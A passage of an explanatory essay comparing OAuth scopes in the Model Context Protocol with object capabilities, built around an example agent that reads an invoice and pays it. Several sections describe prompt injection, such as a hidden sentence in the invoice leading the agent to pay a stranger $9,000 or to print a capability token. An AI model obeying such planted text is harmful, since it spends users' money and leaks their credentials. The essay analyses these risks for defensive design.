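# OAuth scopes in agent tool protocols compared with object capabilities

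## How an agent gets permission to use a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A model on its own produces only text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, such a model proposes the steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. Tools automate these steps. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment. The model invokes it by writing a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The software around the model delivers the message and returns the result to the model as text.

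The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for those messages. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The host is the application the user runs, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. For each outside service, the host creates an MCP client, which talks to exactly one MCP server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on the internet. Under the design in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, each server gets only the parts it needs, and no server can see into another.

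The model is the weak point in that separation, because it takes in its user's instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. A sentence planted in a web page, an invoice or a tool's output can therefore steer what the agent does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, explains that once an agent trusts the output of one compromised server, instructions in that output can shape later calls to servers that nobody has compromised. The article also reports a 78.3% success rate for attacks on an agent with five servers, and credits the figure to a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It names neither the models nor the attacks tested, and its link leads to a different vendor's page, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, though the mechanism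 doesn't depend on it.

In an example we will call the invoice task, a user asks an agent to read invoice 118 and pay Bob the $100 it states. The invoice is one of 2,000 files the user keeps on one MCP server, and the user has an account with another MCP server that sends payments. The file server supports two kinds of permission, `files:read` and `files:write`, and the payment server supports one, `payments:send`. The agent starts with none of them.

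### From refusal to token

MCP bases its authorization on OAuth, the web standard that lets a person give one application access to their data in another without sharing a password. OAuth divides the work among four parties. The resource owner is the user. The OAuth client, here the MCP client, is the program that requests access. The resource server, here the MCP server, holds the data or tools and accepts access tokens. The authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues the tokens. It can share a host with the MCP server or belong to another organization, such as the company that runs an employer's sign-in page. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the resource server to a bouncer, and attributes most confusion about MCP authorization to people treating the two as one.

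Under the revision of 28 July 2026, the client in the invoice task first sends the file server an ordinary request with no credential. The server replies with the HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", and no tool runs. A header in the reply gives the location of a description of the server, and should also list the scopes that the request needs. A scope is a string that names a kind of action a token permits. The sample refusal in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page lists `files:read`, the scope that the agent needs for invoice 118.

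In the next step, discovery, the client fetches the description, a short document that lists the file server's address, the authorization servers it trusts and usually the scopes it supports. If there are several authorization servers, the client picks one. It then fetches a second document from that authorization server, with the addresses for consent and for tokens. The client now has the addresses it needs to request access, and nobody has to enter them by hand. This matters more for agents than for older OAuth applications, since a general-purpose assistant may encounter a server that its developers had never heard of.

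The authorization server has no existing record of the client. MCP's preferred solution is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client uses a URL as its identifier, and the document at that URL gives the authorization server the client's name and the addresses to which it may redirect the user's browser. This identifies the client but doesn't establish that it is trustworthy. As Dissanayaka points out, the authorization server still has to apply its own policy to each client.

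The client then opens a browser at the authorization server's consent page. The request includes the scopes the client wants and a resource indicator, a parameter that identifies the server the token is for. After the user signs in and approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, which the client can exchange for a token.

Two checks protect the authorization code. Before opening the browser, the client generated a random secret and sent only a hash of it. The client must produce the secret to redeem the code, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it. The client must also compare the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded at the start, a check that became compulsory in July 2026. Without it, a client that uses many authorization servers could send a code from an honest server to a malicious one. Authorization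 servers "should" identify themselves in the reply but don't have to, and if a server neither does so nor advertises that it will, the Model Context Protocol lets the client proceed without the check. The maintainers expect to close this gap in a later revision.

The client sends the code and the secret and receives an access token, the credential an OAuth client sends with each request to show what it has been allowed to do. The sample token in the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP* tutorial lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which a client can use to obtain new access tokens while the user is away. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, so clients must not count on getting one. The sample access token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it without further proof. Such a token decodes to a short list of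 statements, signed by the authorization server, that give the issuer, the user, the expiry time, the scope and the audience. The audience is the server or servers for which the token was issued, and only they should accept it.

With the token in hand, the client repeats the request that failed. Trimmed to its essentials, the call that reads the invoice looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
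Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "invoices/118.pdf"}}}
```

The model chose the tool and the path, and the client added the "Authorization" line. The client adds the same line to every later request to this server, whatever tool or path the model chooses. On each request, the file server must check that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it names this server as its audience, and that its scope covers the operation. The server answers an invalid or expired token with another 401. If the token is valid but its scope is insufficient, the server should return 403, "Forbidden", with a list of the missing scopes. The client can then request a token with more scopes from the authorization server, which MCP calls step-up authorization.

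OAuth records the user's consent once, when they click to grant access. Dissanayaka rightly emphasizes that the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. In the invoice task, the user approves `files:read` before the agent has opened any files, and could well approve `payments:send` before either the user or the agent has read invoice 118.

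### Where the rules stop

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Even a remote server that does control access only "should" follow the protocol's authorization rules, which in standards language leaves room for exceptions. The MCP tutorial strongly recommends authorization for any server that handles a user's own emails, documents or databases, but a server without it still conforms to the protocol.

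MCP deliberately leaves local servers out of the OAuth flow. A host can launch an MCP server as a process on the same machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has (MCP calls this arrangement stdio). Such a server should not follow the OAuth rules. It takes its credentials from its environment instead, such as an API key in a variable the user has set. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a page in the documentation for MCP's Python kit, explains that a pipe between two processes has no header to carry a token, so the code that checks tokens never runs, and the only security boundary is the process that launched the server. If the file server in the invoice task were local, there might be no `files:read` scope, and the server could run with the user's own access to the disk.

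The rules also don't specify how the authorization server works internally. Its operator decides how to word the consent screen, which affects how much of the request a user can understand.

The flow assumes that a person is at a browser to give consent, but more and more callers are programs running in a data centre while the user is away. MCP's lead maintainers acknowledge this mismatch in their roadmap, which *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced on 22 August. According to the roadmap, existing servers rely on API keys that users paste in and on long-lived refresh tokens. Using a pasted key involves none of the steps above. There is no discovery or consent page, and the key has no scope or audience unless the company that issued it offers something similar. The flow therefore describes what a careful remote server does in 2026, not how every agent gets access.

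### How the rules got here

The first release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, did not include authorization. The protocol's *Overview* (2024) told developers they could negotiate their own arrangements and invited suggestions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added an authorization framework on 26 March 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog describes it as based on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the standard that was then still a draft. The framework allowed a separate authorization server, but the worked example in that date's Model Context Protocol (2025) specification assumed that the MCP server would both issue tokens and provide the tools. Developers who followed the example therefore had to build a token-issuing service even if they only wanted to offer a few tools.

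The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 18 June 2025 classed MCP servers as resource servers. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the change, wrote that this meant they no longer had to issue tokens or handle sign-in. The revision also required clients to send resource indicators, to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

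On 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol added a way for a server to ask for further scopes in the middle of a task, which its changelog lists as incremental scope consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also made Client ID Metadata Documents a recommended way for a client to identify itself. The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, requires each new client to register with the authorization server, which must then keep a record of every client, including agents that connect only once.

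The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated that older method. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, it also introduced the compulsory issuer check and forbade clients to reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. Its largest change, which was outside authorization, was to remove sessions from MCP. Every request is now self-contained, and a server that needs to keep state between calls gives the model an explicit handle to pass back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) recommends such handles over hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another.

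Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in that revision and notes that none is new to OAuth. Most of MCP's earlier changes to authorization also adopted more of OAuth, and none tried to introduce a kind of permission suited to agents. Dhamsania writes that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are or what they may access. This has been wrong since March 2025 for remote servers that follow the specification, but it is true of local servers and of those that skip authorization, which is optional. Dhamsania is probably right that many servers from the first year still rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

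The July 2026 rules are still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

### What the agent ends up holding

The agent also needs the payment server to finish its task, so the host repeats the flow through a second client. The first token won't work there because its audience is the file server. The payment server rejects the second client's first request, the client finds the authorization server, the user approves, and the client receives a new token.

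The agent now holds two access tokens. One has the file server as its audience and `files:read` as its scope, and the other has the payment server and `payments:send`. The agent lacks `files:write`, which the errand doesn't require, so an attempt to change a file would get a 403. Invoice 118, Bob, and the $100 amount appear only in the arguments the model writes, not in either token. The model writes the payment arguments after reading a document that someone else wrote.

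In an older tradition of computer security, a capability is a single reference that both names a thing and permits its use. MCP's documents use the word in an unrelated sense, to mean a feature that a client or server supports. The agent in the invoice task has two tokens, strings of characters that let it read a file and send money. Is holding those tokens the same as holding capabilities?

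## What makes a permission a capability

Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and gives the classical definition as an object's name paired with a set of rights to that object. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating system keeps a list of these pairs for each running computation. One entry might point to a segment of memory and permit reading it. The computation never handles the pair itself. It refers to an entry by its number in the list, so it cannot request access to an object that has no entry.

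On its face, this doesn't distinguish capabilities from ordinary file permissions, which also connect names with rights. The difference is clearest in a case where ordinary permissions failed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier, with inessential details changed, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had it collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

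SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing records. A customer learned its name, ran the compiler, and gave (SYSX)BILL as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the request came from the compiler, which had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

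Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name that began with SYSX, but that directory didn't exist when the programmer wrote the code, and some people were entitled to put files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the staff added one. The code was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong later, when someone granted the license for an unrelated purpose.

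The operating system's check depended on which program made the request, and the compiler made the request for both files. If the staff had replaced the license with a rule that the compiler may write to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX, BILL would have been safe. But as Hardy notes in a parenthesis, a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and the operating system would have let the compiler ruin the statistics because the compiler had permission to write there. Narrowing the compiler's permissions limits the damage, but no rule based on the compiler's identity can distinguish a write it makes for the staff from one it makes for a customer.

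Tymshare's own fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing whether to open a file under its own license or the customer's authority. This worked for two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. By then the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to an expression with fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

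In a capability system, the staff give the compiler a capability to STAT when they install it. The customer opens a file for the debugging output and passes the opened file to the compiler as a second capability. The compiler writes its statistics through the first capability and its debugging output through the second. A customer who has no permission to write to BILL can't open it, and so can't pass it to the compiler. The attack fails before the compiler does anything, and the compiler needs no list of forbidden names.

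Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term that now covers any program led to use its own authority on a target chosen by someone who lacks that authority. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argues more generally that access lists can't make correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost when one party's message causes another party to send its own. In Hardy's example, when the operating system received the compiler's request for BILL, nothing in the request showed that the name had come from a customer.

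Unix users meet both arrangements every day. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on capability systems, compares two commands that each copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the `cp` program two strings. `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second command, the shell, which is the program that interprets what the user types, opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` only needs to read one file and write to the other. Unix runs both programs with the user's full authority, but only `cp` needs it. The request for invoice 118 resembles the `cp` command because the path `invoices/118.pdf` is a string, and the file server opens whatever file the string names.

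Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy, though. Rajani, Garg and Rezk studied this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), using a small programming language that could run under either of two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, a program may hold a reference to anything, and the system checks permission when the program tries to write. Under the capability rules, a program can't obtain a write reference that it isn't allowed to use. They proved that the access-control rules allow every program the capability rules allow, plus some others, so the two systems are different.

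They also proved that the capability rules stop only some confused-deputy attacks. An attacker who names the target outright, as Tymshare's customer did, fails, but one whose input influences which of its own capabilities the deputy uses can still succeed. For example, a compiler might hold capabilities to both STAT and BILL and choose between them according to a number the customer types. The customer could then make it overwrite BILL without passing a filename or a capability. The researchers found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all such attacks, but these leave a language useless for almost any practical purpose. An agent that chooses its next action after reading a stranger's invoice is in much the same position as the compiler, so *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a retelling of Hardy's story for AI agents by the security company Semgrep, goes too far when it promises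 "No confused deputies."

### Four models and seven properties

A common objection is that access lists and capabilities record the same facts. The argument starts from a table described by the computer scientist Butler Lampson in 1971, which has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each resource, and in each cell the actions that subject may take on that resource. An access list is a column stored with the resource, so the list for invoice 118 includes everyone who may read it. A capability list is a row stored with the subject, so an agent's list includes everything the agent may read.

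*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "Equivalence Myth" for the claim that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. It argues that a table of subjects and resources shows who has access at one moment, but not how a subject names a resource or how the permissions may change. It finds four models in the literature, three of which are called capabilities.

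- **Access lists as columns.** Each resource has a list of the subjects that may use it. A subject refers to a resource by a name, such as a filename, and the system looks for the subject on the list.
- **Capabilities as rows.** Each subject has a list of the resources it may use. The model doesn't settle whether the subject picks an entry from the list or just names a resource and leaves the system to search.
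- **Capabilities as keys.** Each resource has a lock, and subjects hold keys that nobody can forge but any holder can copy. To get in, a subject must choose both a door and a key.
- **Object capabilities.** A subject holds references to objects in the programmer's sense, bundles of data and code that respond to messages. Using an object means sending a message along the reference. There is no separate door to choose.

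Seven properties, labeled A to G in the paper, distinguish these models and the systems built on them. The entries below come from the paper, but its questions are reworded.

| Property | Access lists as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Does naming a resource always convey permission to use it? (No designation without authority) | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
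| B. Can a subject start further subjects of its own? (Dynamic subject creation) | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. Does each subject manage the permissions it holds? (Subject-aggregated authority management) | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| D. Must a subject select which permission to use? (No ambient authority) | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Can a resource act as a subject too? (Composability of authorities) | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
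| F. Must X have access to Y before X can pass Y a permission? (Access-controlled delegation channels) | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. Can subjects create new resources that permissions then cover? (Dynamic resource creation) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Properties A and D help prevent confused deputies. Under ambient authority, a program can't tell its permissions apart, so it can't reserve one for the statistics and another for the customer's output. Keys solve this if the program remembers what each key is for, but a program that tries every key until one works has the compiler's problem again. Property A makes this mistake much harder because whoever names a resource must also supply the permission to use it. It also guarantees Property D, since naming a resource this way selects a permission.

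B and G matter for giving a program no more authority than its job requires. Without B, a user can't start a program as a separate subject with only some of the user's permissions, and without G, permissions can't apply to individual files as people create them. POSIX capabilities, a feature of some Unix-like systems, lack G despite their name. They are a fixed set of flags, one of which permits changing the ownership of any file on the machine.

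Property E lets holders limit and revoke the access they pass on. Suppose Alice holds a reference to a file and wants Bob to read it for a day. She creates a small object that forwards only "read" messages to the file, and gives Bob a reference to that object instead. She keeps a second object that can switch the forwarder off. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were the file. When Alice switches it off, Bob keeps his reference, but he and anyone he passed it to immediately lose access to the file. Alice needs no help from the operating system or the file's owner. David Redell described this arrangement in 1974, and Miller uses it to argue against the common claim that capabilities cannot be revoked.

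*Capability Myths Demolished* is a piece of advocacy. A leading security conference rejected it, according to Miller's mailing-list post *Notice of New Thread* (2003). Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post named after the paper, quotes the critic Jerry Leichter, who admired the work but thought that it "cheats a bit", for instance by answering each thing capabilities supposedly can't do with an extension to the model. Frantz, whom the paper thanks for comments, admitted only to "an overtone of annoyance". Leichter had a point, because the entries marked "in practice" generalize from systems the authors knew, and someone could build an access-list system that earned a "yes" on Property B or C. Property A is better supported, because an access list is kept with the resource and a subject must already have some other way of naming that resource. Rajani and colleagues also used Property A as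 their definition of a capability when they proved that the two kinds of system differ.

### Why a key is less than a reference

A key is data. Its holder can email it, read it out over the telephone or publish it, and whoever receives it can open the door. An object reference can't travel that way. Miller lists the only four ways in which an object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another object, Carol:

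- Bob already had the reference when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
- Whoever created Bob already had a reference to Carol and built it into him.
- Someone with references to both Bob and Carol sent Bob the reference to Carol.

Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, no permission can pass between them, whatever code the objects run.

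In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that capabilities can't stop secrets from leaking from a high security level to a lower one. In his example, Alice works at the low level and may write to a low-level segment of memory. Bob works at the high level and may read that segment but not write to it, so that he can't copy secrets into it. Alice stores her write capability in the segment. Bob reads the capability and can then write there too. The attack works if a capability is a string of bits that can be copied like any other data. Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems, including KeyKOS, keep capabilities separate from data. In such a system, Bob's permission to read data from the segment doesn't let him take a capability out of it.

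That separation needs an operating system or a programming language that every party relies on to enforce it, and Miller acknowledges that the object-capability model applies only where there is one. Machines that don't trust each other can exchange only bits, and a channel that carries bits can carry any permission that consists of bits. No mechanism, capability-based or otherwise, can then block Boebert's attack. Miller's own programming language, E, uses cryptography between machines instead. The machine that hosts an object gives it a random number too long to guess, which Miller calls a Swiss number after the bank accounts. A reference that other machines can use consists of this number, a fingerprint of the host's cryptographic key and some hints about where to find the host. E can also write the reference as a string, which one person can read to another over the telephone.

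Such a string is a capability token. Like an object capability, it names one thing and permits use of that thing, and nobody can forge it. It falls short of an object capability because it can be copied anywhere text can. An MCP client and a remote MCP server usually run on machines under different control, so they can pass each other at most a capability token, however well designed.

This shortfall is a particular problem for AI agents. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues observe in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that capabilities of this kind all rely on secrets, and that nobody knows whether agents built on language models can keep them. A planted instruction could get a model to print a capability token from its context, and the attacker could then use the token from anywhere. If the context instead identified the permission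 only as "entry 5" on a list kept by the host, printing "entry 5" would give the attacker nothing.

Restricting who holds an object reference does not fully restrict who can affect the object, because a holder can act for others without passing the reference on. If Alice may write to the password file and writes whatever Bob asks her to, then Bob can in effect change the passwords. In Miller's terms, Alice has permission and Bob has gained authority. To keep authority from Bob, a designer must control whose requests Alice carries out as well as what she can hand over.

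### A file descriptor, a secret link and an API key

When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system returns a small integer, such as 3, called a file descriptor. The system keeps a table for each running program that matches these integers to open files. The number 3 in another program's table points to some other file or to nothing, so copying the number gives no access. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a program gets a descriptor from the program that started it or from another program that explicitly passes one through the operating system. In the slides' fix for a compiler like Hardy's, a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

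Miller and colleagues rate file descriptors as nearly, but not quite, object capabilities. One shortfall is that a file can't hold descriptors of its own. A descriptor can, however, lead to another program that holds some, and that program can filter requests as Alice's forwarder did. Descriptors also fall short on Property F, because programs pass them to each other through a socket, a communication channel, and an access list controls who may use the socket.

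Many document services offer a secret link, a long, unguessable web address that opens one document for anyone who has it. The link is a capability token because the address both names the document and permits its use, and the service doesn't check who is visiting. A link that works only after the visitor signs in may look identical, but it just names the document, and the permission comes from an access list.

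Passing on a secret link is easy but crude. Someone with an editing link has to ask the service for a view-only link, though some token designs, such as macaroons, let a holder make a narrower token without contacting the service. Everyone who receives the link also shares the same secret. Bucci and colleagues call this "impersonation" and reserve "delegation" for cases where the owner can cut off one recipient without affecting the others and can tell whose grant a request used.

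An API key for a whole account is also a secret string that works for anyone who has it. For a request to close the account, the key is a capability, because it both identifies the account and permits the action. For a request to read invoice 118, the key supplies only the permission. The invoice's name comes separately, in the path, and may come from somebody else. Whether a permission counts as a capability therefore depends on the resource in question, and for the invoice task the resource is one invoice, or one payment to Bob.

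Within the account, the key also works much like ambient authority, because the calling software attaches the same string to every request and never has to choose a permission that fits. Bucci and colleagues recommend that someone who holds a permission for many resources use it to create a permission for the one resource needed, and send only that. Semgrep similarly recommends giving an agent a capability to one document rather than access to the user's whole Google Drive.

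### Six tests

Properties A, D and F supply three tests for comparing OAuth's permissions with capabilities. Marc Stiegler, a capability researcher, listed what people expect when they share things in the physical world, and three more tests come from his list, which Bucci and colleagues reproduce. The list also includes revocation, which matters a great deal in practice but doesn't distinguish capabilities from other permissions, because an access list can provide it by deleting an entry. An object capability passes all six tests. A capability token can pass the first five, depending on its design, but fails the sixth.

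1. **Designation joined to authority.** Does the grant itself identify the particular thing to be acted on, so that nobody can name the thing in a request without supplying permission to use it?
2. **No ambient authority.** Must the requester choose which permission to use for each request?
3. **Attenuation by the holder.** Can a holder make a narrower grant from the one it has, without going back to the issuer?
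4. **Delegation.** Can a holder give another party a grant of its own, which that party can use and pass on, without sharing the holder's credentials?
5. **Combining grants.** Can one request carry grants from different sources, each applying only to the thing it names, as the compiler's two capabilities did?
6. **Control over where grants can travel.** Can a grant reach only those parties to whom its holder already has access?

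## What a scope names, and how an agent's scopes grow

A scope such as `files:read` names an action and a class of things but no particular file, so it does not join designation to authority. In the invoice task, the token works with any path the model writes.

Both scopes permit more than the task needs. The agent has to read one file, but `files:read` lets it read all 2,000, any number of times, until the token expires. It has to make one payment of $100 to Bob, but `payments:send` lets it make any number of payments, to any payee, of any amount the account can cover. If a sentence hidden in invoice 118 leads the model to send a stranger $9,000, the payment server receives a valid token with the required scope, just as it would for Bob's $100.

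Servers should add their own checks. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a common mistake is to rely on a token's scopes without further authorization logic on the server. A file server should check that the files belong to the user, and a payment server might cap each payment at $500. But such checks are based on the user or the account rather than the task. The user owns all 2,000 files, so the ownership check doesn't limit the agent to the ones it needs, and whoever set the cap hadn't seen the invoice.

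The format doesn't require scopes to be this broad, since a scope is an arbitrary string. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server work out the required scopes from a request's arguments, and when the server refuses a request, it may list scopes it has never advertised. A file server could refuse the request for invoice 118 and ask for `files:read:invoices/118.pdf`. The authorization server would then have to recognize that string, explain it on the consent page, and do the same for the other 1,999 files. Payments would need a string for every combination of payee and amount. Most proposals for grants that specify arguments use structured fields instead.

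### Who invents the strings

Neither OAuth nor MCP defines standard scope names for tools, so each service's developers make up their own. An example in Cloudflare's documentation divides everything an MCP server does between `mcp:read` and `mcp:write`. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a finer division used by the software company WunderGraph. An agent needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to see the list of tools and `mcp:tools:call` to call any of them, plus a scope for the particular tool, such as `employees:read`. Fetching a list of employees would take one scope in Cloudflare's example and four in WunderGraph's system.

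MCP also has no standard way for a server to advertise which scopes each tool requires, as Jia and Peng (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*. A client that asks a server for its tools receives their names, descriptions and argument formats. The connection between tools and scopes exists only in the server's own code or configuration. For example, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed code for MCP servers that lets a developer declare the scopes for each tool and checks them before the tool runs. The client still finds out which scopes a tool needs when the server refuses a call.

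Two servers can therefore use `files:read` for different permissions, and one server can change what the string covers. The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns developers against changing a scope's meaning silently. If a user approves `files:read` while the server holds only invoices, and its developers later put tax returns under the same scope, the old consent covers the tax returns too.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a format in which one agent asks another to do work, gives callers more information in advance. Each agent can publish an Agent Card describing itself and its skills. The card can state which scopes each skill requires, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents. Developers still make up the scope strings, and Google Cloud's reference page defines the list of scopes only as a map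 from strings to strings.

A2A requests are weaker than MCP requests, however, because an MCP call includes the tool's name, while an A2A message has no field for the skill. The receiving agent must infer from free text, such as "settle invoice 118", which skill the caller wants and so which scopes apply. A2A's enterprise guidance suggests that a scope might allow some skills and not others, but leaves each receiving agent's implementation to decide what its scopes permit. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) lists insufficient scope granularity among A2A's known weaknesses, based on earlier literature. The paper's own tests were on other protocols.

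AGNTCY's software lets administrators write rules about tool names, such as `gmail_find_email`, in place of abstract scopes. Tool names are more exact, but like scopes, they describe a kind of action without specifying which email it applies to.

### What a client asks for first

An MCP client usually can't interpret a server's scope strings, so the protocol gives it a mechanical rule. If the server's first refusal lists scopes, the client should request those. If it lists none, the client should request every scope in the server's published description. If the description lists none either, the client should omit scopes from its request, and the authorization server applies whatever default it has.

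In the invoice task, the client gets a read-only token if the refusal lists `files:read`. If the refusal lists no scopes, the client also requests `files:write`, although the agent doesn't need to write anything.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance defends this fallback because general-purpose clients don't know enough to choose scopes. Requesting everything leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user on the consent page, which the guidance describes as following the principle of least privilege. That description is hard to accept when the user can only approve or refuse the whole list. The better defence is that servers are supposed to publish only the scopes needed for basic functions. But the same guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake, and warns that an attacker who finds one token in a log then gets `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` together.

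Even when a refusal lists scopes, the list may include more than the failed operation requires. Servers can list only the required scopes, but the approach labelled "recommended" adds related scopes that commonly work together, to save the user from further prompts. An "extended" approach adds scopes the client may need soon. The client must treat the list as authoritative for the current operation, and it can't tell which scopes the operation doesn't need.

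### Step-up authorization

Agents often discover partway through a task that they need another kind of permission. The Model Context Protocol changelog lists the step-up procedure for this case as SEP-835, and the July 2026 revision changed how clients add up their scopes. The procedure now works as follows:

1. The client calls a tool with a valid token that lacks a required scope. The server should answer with a 403, the error code `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the operation needs. It should list them all at once, so that the user doesn't face a separate consent page for each.
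2. The client computes the union of the scopes it has previously requested and the scopes in the refusal.
3. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve the combined list, and receives a new token.
4. The client repeats the original call. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

A client that acts for a user should attempt this procedure. A program that acts on its own behalf may give up instead.

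An agent may ask the user to approve a new scope for one call, but the resulting token isn't limited to that call. If the agent asks for `files:write` to mark invoice 118 as paid, a user who agrees also lets the agent overwrite the other 1,999 files.

We can see how the scopes accumulate by imagining that the file server had four unrelated scopes instead of two and that an agent carried out four operations in turn.

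| Operation | Scope it needs | Scopes in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 118 | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Mark it as paid | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Share it with an accountant | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` |
| Delete a duplicate | `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share`, `files:delete` |

Each operation needs only one scope, but the number of scopes on the token grows from one to four. If the agent's fifth operation is to read another invoice, perhaps one from a stranger, it will have permission to delete every file on the server while reading it. MCP defines a response to a token with too few scopes, but not to one with too many. Refreshing the token normally renews the same scopes unless the client asks for fewer.

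### Why clients keep the old scopes

The union rule fixed a defect. Soormally tested WunderGraph's server with an example client from MCP's TypeScript SDK. The client obtained `employees:read` and fetched the list of employees. When it then called the `update_employee_mood` tool, the server refused and listed `employees:write` as the required scope. The client's code replaced its old scope with the new one, so the next token permitted writing but not reading. The following request needed `employees:read`, so the client requested that scope and lost `employees:write`. This cycle kept repeating, and the browser opened for consent each time.

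The client may not have been at fault, because the specification at the time expected servers to include a client's existing scopes in each refusal, which would have made replacing the old list harmless. But RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for bearer tokens, defines the list in a refusal as the scopes necessary for the requested resource. Soormally argued that the MCP text made servers inspect each client's token and report its existing scopes along with those the operation required. WunderGraph's server followed the RFC by default, with a setting that added the existing scopes for clients that couldn't keep track of them. MCP adopted the RFC's approach in proposal SEP-2350, under which the server lists the scopes an operation needs and the client keeps track of those it has requested.

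Remembering earlier scopes spares users from answering the same question repeatedly. An agent that reads and then edits five invoices, one after another, alternates between two scopes over ten steps. The user could see ten consent pages if each new token replaced the last, but sees only two with the union of the scopes. Tabata connects the rule to long-running agent work, where a task may need further privileges as new information turns up.

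Another way out of the loop is for the client to keep both tokens and send whichever one fits the call. If the authorization server left the older token valid, the user would again see two consent pages, and no request would carry more scopes than it needed. The client would also be choosing a permission for each request, as a capability system requires. However, the client would have to know which scope each tool needs, and MCP gives it no standard way to learn this except by making a call and being refused.

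Step-up authorization also depends on software support, which has been patchy. According to a February bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), users of the code editor Cursor had to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add one scope. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, notes that OpenAI's documentation told servers to put the insufficient-scope error inside an ordinary tool result, whereas MCP calls for a 403. Such obstacles give developers a reason to request every scope at the first connection.

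### Letting users refuse, or asking them once

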